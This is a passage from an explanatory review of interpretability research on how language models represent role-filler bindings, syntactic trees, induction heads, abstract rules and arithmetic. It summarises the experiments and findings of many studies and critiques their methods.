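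Nearly all the fits scored well above this level when several pairs were missing. The exceptions were interleaving with the standard transformer, the first layer of some language models, and arithmetic in GPT-OSS. In a preliminary run with two missing pairs, arithmetic scored only 0.43, below the chance level of 0.5, while the other five GPT-OSS tasks scored 0.94 or higher. Every digit from 1 to 9 was missing from one of the three number positions, which may have left too little data to learn from. The model may also separate digit from position less cleanly when it represents numbers.

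Some of these results depended on adding a penalty that made the equation use fewer dimensions. In the three language models tested, the penalty raised accuracy on sentences with several missing pairs from close to zero to between 0.86 and 0.90. But the penalty can't create the structure by itself. McCoy and colleagues built one artificial network with systematic codes and another with an unrelated random vector for each pair. The equation matched both networks when it was fitted on every pair, but it handled missing pairs only in the systematic network.

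This is good evidence against fixed "John-as-subject" units in most of these networks. However, the tested combinations were new only to the equation. GPT-OSS's training data presumably included most of the words in many positions, so the test doesn't show that the model could handle a word in a role where that word had never appeared.

### One equation for several methods

If networks do use this code, it should explain why other methods of analyzing them work. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested this by fitting the equation once and deriving other tools from it. For example, unbinding gives a probe's weights directly. It inverts W to estimate the summed matrix, multiplies the estimate by the unbinding vector for a role, and compares the result with each filler vector.

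Zhang and McCoy tested the derived probe on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". In EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns a text into a single vector, the probe identified the subject every time, slightly better than a trained probe. In ModernBERT, a similar model, it was 89.61 per cent accurate, compared with 99.26 per cent for the trained probe. Zhang and McCoy also used the equation to predict how a model's vectors would differ if the sentence had another subject. Patches built from these predictions had almost exactly the same effects as ordinary patches in three language models, with correlations above 0.999.

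The patching result doesn't establish systematic binding, because the sentences differed only in the subject, and a table with one vector for each noun as subject would have worked equally well. In a further experiment with three embedding models, Zhang and McCoy withheld some noun–role pairs when fitting the equation. The equation explained 95 per cent of the variation in the vectors for sentences with the withheld pairs, and 97 per cent for the others. This supports systematic binding, but the experiment didn't include the language models.

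The equation also fitted the language models less closely, explaining between 64 and 74 per cent of the variation at the full stop, even though every sentence had the same form. The unexplained variation need not affect behaviour. In a recurrent network that reversed lists, the equation explained only 83 per cent of the variation, yet the network made no errors with the fitted vectors. But in the language models, the unexplained variation could include interactions between words that the equation cannot express.

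### Which code, and how networks produce it

Even a perfect fit would not show that a network uses tensor products in particular, because DISCOVER would also fit several other codes that combine fillers with roles and add up the results. Holographic reduced representations, for example, compress each filler–role pair into a vector no longer than the original ones. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major codes of this type are special cases of their equation, given suitable vectors and a suitable W. The results therefore support the whole family of codes.

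The equation also describes only the finished vectors, not how the model produces them. Standard transformers have no component designed to compute tensor products, and McCoy and colleagues did not trace which attention heads or MLP layers write the role–filler pairs into the residual stream, or how later layers read them out.

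## Syntactic trees in the geometry of word representations

The vector at a full stop mostly records a sentence's words in order, which is a poor guide to who did what. In "The dog that the cats chase barks", the dog barks, although "cats" is closer to the verb. Linguists represent such relations with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, called its head. This sentence has seven words and six links, or edges:

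- dog – barks (subject)
- chase – dog (relative clause)
- cats – chase (subject)
- that – chase (object)
- The – dog (article)
- the – cats (article)

"Dog" and "barks" are five words apart in the sentence but one edge apart in the tree. "Chase" and "barks" are next to each other in the sentence but two edges apart in the tree, because the path between them runs through "dog". A model that writes "barks" rather than "bark" has somehow connected the verb to the singular noun. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every word, so it could represent the tree in the relations between vectors, even if no single vector contains it.

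### Distances that match a tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, proposed that distances between word vectors encode distances in the tree. Their structural probe computes

d(i, j) = |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|²

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words at one layer, and the bars stand for length. The matrix B picks out some directions in the vector space and ignores the rest. Training adjusts B until d(i, j) is as close as possible to the number of edges between the two words, over all pairs of words in thousands of sentences that linguists have parsed. The same B has to work for every sentence.

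Squaring the length makes it possible for a tree to fit exactly. Suppose each edge is a step of length 1 in its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Going from "chase" to "dog" to "barks" then takes two perpendicular steps, and by Pythagoras the squared distance between the ends is 1² + 1² = 2, the number of edges. The unsquared distance would be about 1.4. (Hewitt and Manning chose the square because it worked better in practice.)

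The probe turns distances into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One method is to link the closest pair first, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that is already connected through other words. With invented distances for four of the words:

| Pair | Edges in the tree | Probe's distance |
|---|---|---|
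| cats – chase | 1 | 0.9 |
| dog – chase | 1 | 1.1 |
| dog – barks | 1 | 1.3 |
| chase – barks | 2 | 1.8 |
| dog – cats | 2 | 2.1 |
| cats – barks | 3 | 2.9 |

The first three pairs connect all four words, and all three are correct. If the distance between "chase" and "barks" were 1.2, the method would link them instead of "dog" and "barks".

The usual measure is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the true edges that the probe finds. If the probe made only that one mistake in the full sentence, it would find five of the six edges and score 83 per cent, even though it missed the edge between the main verb and its subject. Linking every word to the next one would find three of the six.

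A second probe, trained in the same way, uses |Bhᵢ|² to estimate a word's depth, the number of edges between it and the top of the tree. "Barks" has depth 0 here and "cats" has depth 3. When two words are linked, the shallower one is the head.

### The original scores

Hewitt and Manning tested two models that now count as early ones. BERT is a transformer from Google that reads a whole sentence at once and learned by filling in masked words. ELMo is a recurrent network. The scores on newspaper text were:

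| What the tree comes from | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8 |
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9 |
| The same embeddings, averaged over nearby words | 51.7 |
| The same embeddings, passed through an untrained network | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The untrained network is the most useful comparison because it mixes information between words without having learned anything about language. BERT-large beat it by almost 23 points, although BERT's training included no parse trees. The depth probe also found the top word of the tree in about 90 per cent of sentences. A matrix B with 64 to 128 output dimensions did as well as a larger one, so the tree occupies a small part of BERT-large's 1,024-dimensional vectors.

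These scores don't measure how much syntax a model contains. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with an ordinary parser that had equally few parameters, and the parser's UUAS in English was 11.1 points higher. Hewitt and Manning had expected other probes to do better, because theirs tests the stricter idea that one fixed geometry gives the tree distance between every pair of words.

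### The type and direction of each link

Distances alone can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", because in both sentences each noun is one edge from the verb and two edges from the other noun. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) studied the transformed vectors Bh themselves. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues then trained a probe to identify relations from the direction between two words (*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, 2024).

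Their polar probe keeps the structural probe's distance target and adds a second one. For two linked words, let s = B(hᵢ − hⱼ) be the step from one to the other. For every two edges, training reduces

(cos(s, s′) − t)²

where cos(s, s′) is 1 if the steps point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, and t is 1 if the edges have the same relation and 0 otherwise. All subject edges should therefore point in one direction and all object edges in another. To label a new edge, the probe compares its step with the average step for each relation and picks the best match, ignoring sign. The sign then shows which word is the head.

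Suppose "chase" is at (0, 0), the subject step is (1, 0) and the object step is (0, 1). In "cats chase dogs", "cats" is at (1, 0) and "dogs" is at (0, 1). In "dogs chase cats", they trade places. The distances are the same in both sentences, but the directions show who is chasing whom.

The probe identified the link, its direction and its type correctly for 70.2 per cent of edges in BERT-large, 62.9 per cent in Llama 2 7B and 60.6 per cent in Mistral 7B. In Llama 2 this was almost twice the structural probe's score, with no loss in UUAS. Diego-Simón and colleagues also measured how often two edges with the same relation pointed in more similar directions than two edges with different relations. The figure was 95 per cent with the probe, 80 per cent without it, and 50 per cent, which is chance, when they trained the probe on an untrained model. They suggest that the figure without the probe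 is so high because words of the same class have similar vectors. The difference between the vectors of a noun and its article is then similar from one pair to the next, so the polar probe may partly be detecting word class.

The researchers also tested nesting with 100 sentences like "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher", along with shorter versions. The representations of the main clause's words had almost the same arrangement whether or not other clauses interrupted them, and relations kept their directions at different levels of the tree. We would expect this from a model with a reusable role for "subject".

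However, the polar code can't meet both targets exactly, even in principle. In "the big old dog", both adjectives have the same relation to "dog". If that relation were a single step of length 1, "big" and "old" would land on the same point, although they are two edges apart in the tree.

### Phrases first, then clauses

UUAS usually peaks in the middle layers, which suggests that a model builds the tree gradually. *Derivational Probing* (2025) looks at the order in which the pieces appear. In "The concert caused a major stir", the small pieces are phrases like "a major stir", and the large one is the skeleton that joins "concert" and "stir" to "caused". For each piece, the paper trains probes on successively more layers and computes

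expected layer = Σ (ℓ × gain at layer ℓ) / Σ (gain at layer ℓ)

where the gain is the rise in UUAS when layer ℓ is added. If the score for a piece rose by 10 points at layer 2 and by 30 points at layer 6, its expected layer would be (2 × 10 + 6 × 30)/40 = 5.

In BERT, phrases appeared in earlier layers than the skeleton, the same order some conventional parsers follow. In GPT-2, both appeared at about the same layers. But the expected layer shows only where a probe can read a piece of the tree, and the model may have computed that piece earlier in some other form.

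The paper also links this timing to errors in agreement. BERT had to prefer "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" to the same sentence with "avoids". The skeleton tended to appear too early when BERT-base failed and too late when BERT-large failed. The paper infers that there is a best time for assembling the clause. This is a lot to conclude from 16 errors by one model and 17 by the other, especially as the timing was off in opposite directions in the two models.

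### Nearby words and nested clauses

An average over ordinary text is a poor guide to sentences like the one about the dog, because most edges in ordinary text are short. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) generated 80,000 sentences to test both probes on the link between a subject and its verb. When adverbs came between the two, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Depth also mattered, and in natural text the probes did no better than distances between the model's raw vectors once the head was ten edges down the tree.

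When a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to link the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse", and they produced more wrong trees than right ones. Errors were more common when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. In nested clauses, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", accuracy was highest for the innermost subject and verb, which are adjacent, and lower for the outer pairs. People also find the outer links hard, but they have no trouble with the prepositional phrases.

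It is hard to know how much of this is the fault of the models. The probes learned from text in which most links are between neighbours, so they may have picked up that bias themselves. And BERT-base chose the right verb in 984 of 1,000 sentences with a noun in between, which suggests that it connects subjects to verbs more reliably than probes can detect. (The probe errors were also somewhat less common in BERT than in Llama 2 and Mistral.)

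Models that read from left to right also cannot always encode the correct tree distance between two words in those words' vectors, because later words can change it. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog were falling", "boy" and "dog" are joint subjects, one edge apart. Replacing "were" with "was" makes "the dog was falling" a separate clause and puts the two nouns three edges apart. A left-to-right model computes the vectors for both nouns before it reaches the verb, so the distance between them is the same in both sentences and must be wrong in at least one. The model could still add the correct structure to the vectors of later words, but this probe would not detect it.

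The predictability of the words barely affected the probes, as one would expect of a code for structure. But these sentences still used familiar words. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell in which probes did not generalize well to "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace real words with nonsense ones. Part of what a probe detects as syntax must therefore come from knowledge about particular words, such as that "cats" and "chase" are a likely subject and verb in any order.

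In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) tried to separate syntax from word identity. They predicted BERT's vectors from a list of features, then left out either the features that identify the word or those that describe its syntax. Leaving out the word features worsened the predictions more, but leaving out the syntactic features also worsened them, so the syntactic features add something that word identity doesn't explain. However, the syntactic features included the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length, so some of their contribution may be plain word order.

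### Do better trees mean better grammar?

If models used the trees that probes decode when judging grammar, models with clearer trees might make fewer grammatical errors. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It tested grammatical judgment with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one detail, such as "avoid" and "avoids", and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

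UUAS explained only about 5 per cent of the differences between models in BLiMP scores, which was not statistically significant. The link was significant for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement between words like "himself" and the nouns they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe trained to read similarities in word meaning also predicted scores on one of the other phenomena.

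They also checked, sentence by sentence, whether models got agreement right when the probe found the edge between subject and verb, and wrong when the probe missed it. For most models, this held in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases on three of four difficult test sets.

This is good evidence that a probe score is a poor measure of a model's grammar, but weaker evidence that models don't use trees. Agarwal and colleagues probed each model at the layer with the highest UUAS, which may not be the layer that matters for agreement, and they did not intervene on the models. A probe that often misses distant subjects could also fail to predict behaviour even if every model relied on a perfect tree.

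The models may also represent a different kind of tree from the one that probes look for. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared questions like these in 13 models:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The pronoun and the last verb are one edge apart in all three questions, so a probe that measured only edges would give the same distance each time. In every model, compared with the first question, the distance was longer in the second and shorter in the third. The differences were modest, about 0.1 to 0.5 on distances of 2 to 3. Chen and Chin explain them with a theory from Noam Chomsky's Minimalist programme. In this theory, sentences are built in stages called phases, and words that complete a phase together should be more closely tied.

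Parts of this have simpler explanations. "To" separates the words in the second question, and probes are sensitive to word distance. "He" can only be a subject, whereas "him" usually isn't one. To rule these explanations out, Chen and Chin patched only the earlier verb ("see", "expect" or "think"). In 8 of the 13 models, this changed the distance between pronoun and verb and the distance between "what" and the pronoun in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. The models therefore seem to represent what kind of clause a verb introduces. But the theory predicts the shorter distance in the third question only if sharing a phase shortens the distance more than another phase boundary lengthens it. The experiment also measured changes in the probe's distances, not in the models' output.

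### Editing the tree

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, ran the more direct test of changing the tree and observing the model's output. They gave BERT ambiguous sentences with a masked word:

The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling.

The verb "were" makes the boy and the dog joint subjects, while "was" starts a new clause with the dog alone as its subject. The researchers adjusted BERT's vectors at one layer in small steps until a probe decoded the tree they wanted, then ran the remaining layers on the result. With the tree for joint subjects, the probability of plural verbs rose at layers 6 to 14, among others. A second set of sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet … ran", gave similar results. One tree led BERT to assign higher probability to adverbs like "suddenly", and the other to words like "she" that could be the subject of "ran".

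These results are stronger evidence than a successful patch along a trained direction would be, because the probes were trained only to predict trees, not to find directions that change the masked word. However, the probe that worked best had three layers, and a flexible probe may rely on anything correlated with a certain tree, including whether the subject is plural. That could explain the verb results, but it is a less plausible explanation of the adverb results.

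The same edits had no consistent effect on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, even though probes could read trees from its vectors very well. When the model was asked "Who was desperate?" about "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", its answer mostly did not depend on which tree the vectors encoded. Editing depth instead of distance also had no consistent effect, even in the original BERT. A probe can therefore find a tree in a model that uses it for only one task or hardly at all.

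Other interventions concern filler–gap dependencies, in which a word is interpreted in a different position from where it appears. "I know what the cats chased" is complete because "what" is the object of "chased", while "I know that the cats chased" still needs an object. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) uses distributed alignment search to find directions in Pythia models that control whether the model predicts an object next. If patching such a direction from the first sentence into the second makes the model predict a full stop, the direction encodes something like "the object has already appeared".

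The paper also trains directions on all the constructions but one and tests them on the one left out, to guard against directions that work only for one sentence pattern. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), which reviews the results, the 6.9-billion-parameter model shared a representation across seven constructions, but unevenly. Directions trained on common constructions, such as questions, transferred to rare ones, such as "The mouse, the cats chased". Patches also worked better when both sentences were about living things, or both about objects. A rule over variables would not depend on how common a construction is or on whether the sentences are about living things or objects.

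Together with the edits to GPT-OSS that moved adjectives and clauses to new grammatical positions, these studies show that syntactic information affects what some models predict, but not that models use all the structure that would help them. In *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, Gao, Wang and Ding (2026) gave two models an extra attention pathway to phrases supplied by a separate parser. With further training, BLiMP accuracy rose from 78.58 to 83.12 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 79.95 to 84.61 per cent in Llama 3 8B. The parser should have added little if these models had already built accurate trees and used them fully.

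### A tree built from parts

Even a tree that a model uses may not contain phrases as parts, which Fodor and Pylyshyn require of a classical system. The structural probe's tree contains only words and consists of distances between their vectors. No vector has to stand for a phrase such as "the dog that the cats chase".

A transformer could still make use of such distances. The squared distance between two words expands to

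|Bhᵢ|² + |Bhⱼ|² − 2(Bhᵢ)·(Bhⱼ)

and the last term is a dot product of the kind that an attention head computes from queries and keys. A head whose matrices resembled B would tend to attend to words that are close in the tree, apart from the effect of the other word's depth. Some heads do attend along particular grammatical relations, as earlier work cited in *Derivational Probing* found, but the structural and polar probes don't test whether those heads rely on this geometry.

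Phrases are easier to look for in models trained on artificial grammars, because the researcher knows the exact rules and the symbols have no meanings that could reveal the structure. In 2023 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained GPT-style models on long strings from invented grammars with several levels of nesting. The models learned to produce valid strings, their internal vectors encoded the phrases at each level, and their attention resembled a standard parsing method that combines short phrases into longer ones. This is closer to a tree built from parts than anything the probes have found in natural language. But training on a single grammar strongly rewards learning it exactly, whereas a language model can often guess from the words alone which noun goes with a verb, because dogs bark and cats don't.

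The best evidence that language models have reusable parts is that they represent the same relation with the same direction at different levels of nesting, and use one filler–gap representation for several constructions. A stricter test would move the representation of a whole phrase, such as "the dog that the cats chase", from subject position to the object position of a new sentence, at a nesting depth where the model has rarely seen such a phrase. The edits to GPT-OSS come close to this test, but they changed each word's role separately, and the sentences followed familiar patterns.

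## What makes these mechanisms form during training

Induction heads appear abruptly, much as the model trained to follow chains of variables improved in distinct phases. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of their models during training and scored each one for induction heads and for in-context learning, which they measured as the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, both scores jumped after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for large models was only 1 or 2 per cent of training. The gap rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 nats in both small and large models, and it stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

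This timing suggests that induction heads cause the improvement, but the two could have a common cause. At this point in training, models may be learning to combine heads in different layers, and induction heads may be only one result. Olsson and colleagues also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, too few to show that the two changes coincided exactly. The altered keys provide better evidence, because they let one-layer models learn from context and made the improvement come earlier in deeper models.

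The timing depends on how the model is trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training updates before induction heads form is about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. With 1,024-token sequences, the formula gives about 2,800 updates (46 million tokens) for 16 sequences per update, and about 780 updates (407 million tokens) for 512.

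Repetition in the text determined how strong the heads became. None formed when the sequences were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30 per cent of the text chunks contained a repeated pair of tokens.

### Why the change is sudden

An induction head has several parts that do little by themselves. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, studied the same kind of labelled-item task as Muşat and colleagues, with N items in each sequence. If a is the strength of the first layer's step (linking each label to its item) and b is the strength of the second layer's (matching the query), Reddy's simplified model gives

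p = e^a / (e^a + N)

w = e^(bp) / (e^(bp) + 2N)

where p is the attention from a label to its item, and w is the attention from the query to the correct label. With eight pairs:

| a | b | Attention to the correct label (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.88 |

Strengthening one step has almost no effect until the other is in place, so progress is slow at first and then very fast.

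The network learns a third step first, which turns the retrieved label into an output. Reddy's network began by learning to guess among the eight labels in the sequence instead of all 32 possible labels. This improved its guesses only modestly, but it trained the output step, which then gave the two attention steps a stronger training signal. When Reddy removed this phase by including every possible label in every sequence, only two of six runs learned to look up the answer.

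Muşat and colleagues proved that in their simplified model, the network learns the steps in the reverse of the order it uses them. Untrained attention averages everything in the sequence, including the correct label, so the output step can start learning immediately. The untrained first layer also leaves a faint trace of each item at its label, which is enough for the matching step to start improving. The first layer learns last. The total learning time grows with the square of the number of pairs. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) measured an exponent of 2.25 on a similar task, so doubling the number of pairs makes learning take almost five times as long.

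Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite in ordinary text, where induction heads formed after fewer updates when sequences were longer. This is probably because a longer stretch of text contains more repetitions and more tokens to predict. In the artificial tasks, a longer sequence only adds wrong labels to choose from.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested the idea of interacting parts by fixing some of them at their ideal values throughout training. With the first layer fixed this way, the sudden change came after about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they also fixed the matching step, so that the network only had to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly. Adding more kinds of item slowed matching, and adding more labels slowed copying. The effect of labels fits Godey and Artzi's evidence that large vocabularies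 make copying hard to learn.

### Data that favour looking things up

A network can often memorise answers instead of learning to look them up. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. In the basic version, each kind of character always had the same label, so the network could either memorise the labels or look them up earlier in the sequence. To see which it did, the researchers tested it on new characters with randomly assigned labels.

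Lookup became more common when the same character tended to appear several times in one sequence, as names do in a story. It also became more common when there were more kinds of character (each therefore rarer), when a character's label could change between sequences, and when examples of the same character varied more. Most of these changes reduced memorisation. But when the frequency of each character was roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the network did both, memorising the common characters and looking up new ones. Word frequencies in natural languages follow a similar pattern, although the best pattern for a network may depend on how it is trained.

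Reddy reproduced these effects in a network with two attention layers and explained them as a race between two methods. Once one method reduces the errors to near zero, little error remains to drive learning of the other.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that a network can replace one mechanism with another during training. They trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, in which each symbol depended only on the one before. The network memorised the processes when there were few of them, but when there were many it formed an induction head that estimated the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, which also worked for new processes. With an intermediate number, it learned this general method first and later replaced it with memorisation. A mechanism found partway through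 training may therefore not last.

Adding a pattern to the training data doesn't always produce the matching mechanism. Sabry and Belz tried adding sequences followed by the same tokens in reverse, as well as ordinary repeated sequences, but the attention heads' scores for backward copying stayed near zero.

Training text also differs from random sequences in that people wrote it. McCoy and colleagues point out that symbolic structure may emerge in networks only because symbolic systems produced their training data. Language models are trained on orders of magnitude more language than children encounter, so a learner exposed to only as much language as a child might still need some built-in disposition towards symbols.

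### Learning ABA and ABB from scratch

Li and Webb studied which conditions produce the mechanisms that Yang and colleagues found in Llama 3. They trained 12-layer models with the GPT-2 Small architecture on prompts containing one complete example and two further tokens. Given "iac ilege iac ks ixe", for example, the model should answer "ks". Using patching, they found three symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, with the same attention pattern as those in Llama 3.

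To measure how far a model relied on such a signal, Li and Webb averaged its vectors at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. Call the averages e_A and e_B. In a new ABA prompt, they changed the vector h at the third token to

h′ = h − e_A + e_B

at every layer, and made the reverse change in ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives the answer that the other rule requires. It depended heavily on the diversity of the training data:

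| What varied | Flip rate with low diversity | Flip rate with high diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | near 0% when all were | 98% when none were |
| Vocabulary size | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

The first result is the least surprising. Models trained on very few examples got new prompts wrong and had evidently memorised the old ones. The second result, which is more informative, involves a shortcut. If "iac" only ever appears in role A, a model that sees it in third place can identify the rule as ABA without comparing any tokens. All of these models did well on prompts in which the tokens kept their usual roles, but those that could use the shortcut had low flip rates.

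Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so tokens that had always been A became B. With a vocabulary of 100 and every token tied to a role, the model failed this test. Models with larger vocabularies passed at every level of bias, presumably because comparing two tokens is easier than learning the roles of thousands of them.

The numbers are easier to compare within a row than between rows. With a vocabulary of 100 and no role bias, the flip rate is 98 per cent in the detailed results for role bias but 5 per cent in the vocabulary experiment. Measurements at different points in training could explain the difference. The ten rules also used five-token patterns such as ABCBA instead of three-token ones, so the longer patterns may have contributed to the higher flip rate.

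With a vocabulary of 50, the standard model's flip rate was 0 per cent when it first solved the task and rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. This resembles grokking, in which a network finds a general solution long after it has fitted its training data, except that here the first solution already worked on new prompts. A much smaller model with two layers took longer to solve the task, but its flip rate was already 96 per cent when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity for the standard model's first solution.

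### Removing parts of the transformer

Several features of transformers look useful for handling symbols, so Li and Webb removed them one at a time from models with a vocabulary of 10,000. One model had separate MLP weights at each position but shared attention weights and embeddings across positions. Another used the same matrix for queries, keys and values, which removes the separation between where a head attends and what information it takes from there. Both had a flip rate of 100 per cent, the same as the ordinary transformer. A third model computed attention scores with a small network instead of a dot product, and its flip rate averaged about 90 per cent.

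They then removed attention altogether by training a multilayer perceptron on the embeddings of all the tokens, joined into one long vector. The perceptron reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs. Role bias lowered its flip rate just as it did in the transformer, and the perceptron failed the reversed-role test under the same conditions. The main difference was that the perceptron needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, while the transformer needed about 20,000.

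Li and Webb conclude that symbolic mechanisms form mainly because the training data is diverse, and that the architecture's built-in features are not necessary. This is convincing for their task, but the task has only five tokens in fixed places. Chan and colleagues found that recurrent networks never did better than chance at looking up labels, although transformers of the same size learned to do so from the same data. The sequences in that study had 17 elements, which a recurrent network has to compress into a single state as it reads, whereas Li and Webb's perceptron received its whole input at once.

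The perceptron's success doesn't refute Marcus or Boix-Adserà and colleagues either. Their arguments concern symbols a network has never seen, while Li and Webb's test prompts appear to combine familiar tokens in new ways.

A second task required models to bind attributes to entities. They read two pairs and a query, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and had to answer "tall". Li and Webb swapped the average vectors for "first pair" and "second pair" at the query and counted how often the model gave the other person's attribute. The transformer and a perceptron with eight blocks did so every time. When each token could only be an entity or only an attribute, the transformer's rate fell to 44 per cent, and with a vocabulary of five it was 23 per cent. Diversity therefore mattered here too, but bias had a weaker effect than in the ABA task.

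### One flip rate, several mechanisms

A high flip rate is good evidence that the model has a signal for the rule that doesn't depend on particular tokens. The vector that Li and Webb add is an average over other prompts, so it can't by itself specify the output "ixe". The model has to combine the new rule with the tokens in the current prompt. But like the patching tests in Llama 3, the flip rate doesn't show whether the signal is a reusable role or a label for the whole rule.

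A low flip rate is harder to interpret. When tokens are not tied to roles, no single token reveals the rule, so even a model with a flip rate of 0 per cent must compare tokens. It might record the result differently for each token, which would support Li and Webb's description of this solution as non-symbolic. Alternatively, it might compare the tokens at the final position, where an edit to the third token would miss the comparison.

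The flip rate is also of little use for working out how a network applies the rule. Li and Webb's transformers had neither the symbolic induction heads nor the retrieval heads of Llama 3. The vector at the final position held both candidate tokens in separate subspaces, one for each role, and later layers rotated them depending on the rule. As a simplified example, suppose the vector is (ks, ixe) and the output step reads the second entry. Under ABB, the model leaves the vector unchanged and answers "ixe". Under ABA, it rotates the vector a quarter turn to (−ixe, ks) and answers "ks".

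The evidence for this comes from recording the vectors, not changing them. Li and Webb trained probes on prompts with one rule and tested them on prompts with the other. In the first five layers the probes tracked which token had which role, and from layer 7 they tracked which token was the answer. The prompts contained only one complete example, so symbolic induction heads had nothing to combine. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads would form only with a wider range of rules and more uncertainty about which one applies.

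The perceptron's method is unknown. A perceptron has no separate vector for the third token, so Li and Webb made a much broader edit, adding the difference to its entire hidden state at every block. The flip rate of 100 per cent shows that the rule has a consistent effect somewhere in the network, but not that the network has anything like a symbol abstraction head. Gibson and colleagues similarly showed that two different circuits in a transformer can in principle make the same optimal predictions.

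Patching the whole vector at the final position could help tell the mechanisms apart. That distinction matters for whether learned structure supports implementationalism. In Llama 3, a patch from the middle layers should transfer only the role, and the retrieval heads should then fetch a token from the target prompt. In the rotation models, the vector already contains the donor's two tokens, so the patched model should answer with one of them.

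## Where rule-like behaviour breaks down

Li and Webb's networks applied the same rule by different methods. Other networks get right answers by methods that hardly resemble a rule, and arithmetic is the best-studied example.

### Arithmetic without the textbook method

A child working out 226 − 68 on paper starts with the ones column, borrows a ten, and moves left, following a procedure that works for any digits. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar procedure in four open models, which had to answer without writing out any steps.

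In Llama 3 8B, "226 − 68 =" is four tokens, because every number up to 1,000 has its own token. A few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers write the answer from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough for each operation. (A neuron is one entry in the long vector inside an MLP layer.) Most of them respond to a simple pattern in the problem. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. The rough sizes of the two numbers are enough to activate it, without the exact answer.

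Suppose three neurons are active, and each adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits its pattern. The last two patterns are invented:

| Pattern | 148 | 155 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The right answer, 158, wins although no neuron singled it out and nothing was borrowed. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

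They matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to patterns of this kind. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. They also tracked Pythia-6.9B through training and found that the heuristics accumulated gradually, unlike induction heads, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

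The tokeniser may explain part of this result. A model that receives 226 as a single token does not get separate digits to work through column by column, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with one token per digit might work differently.

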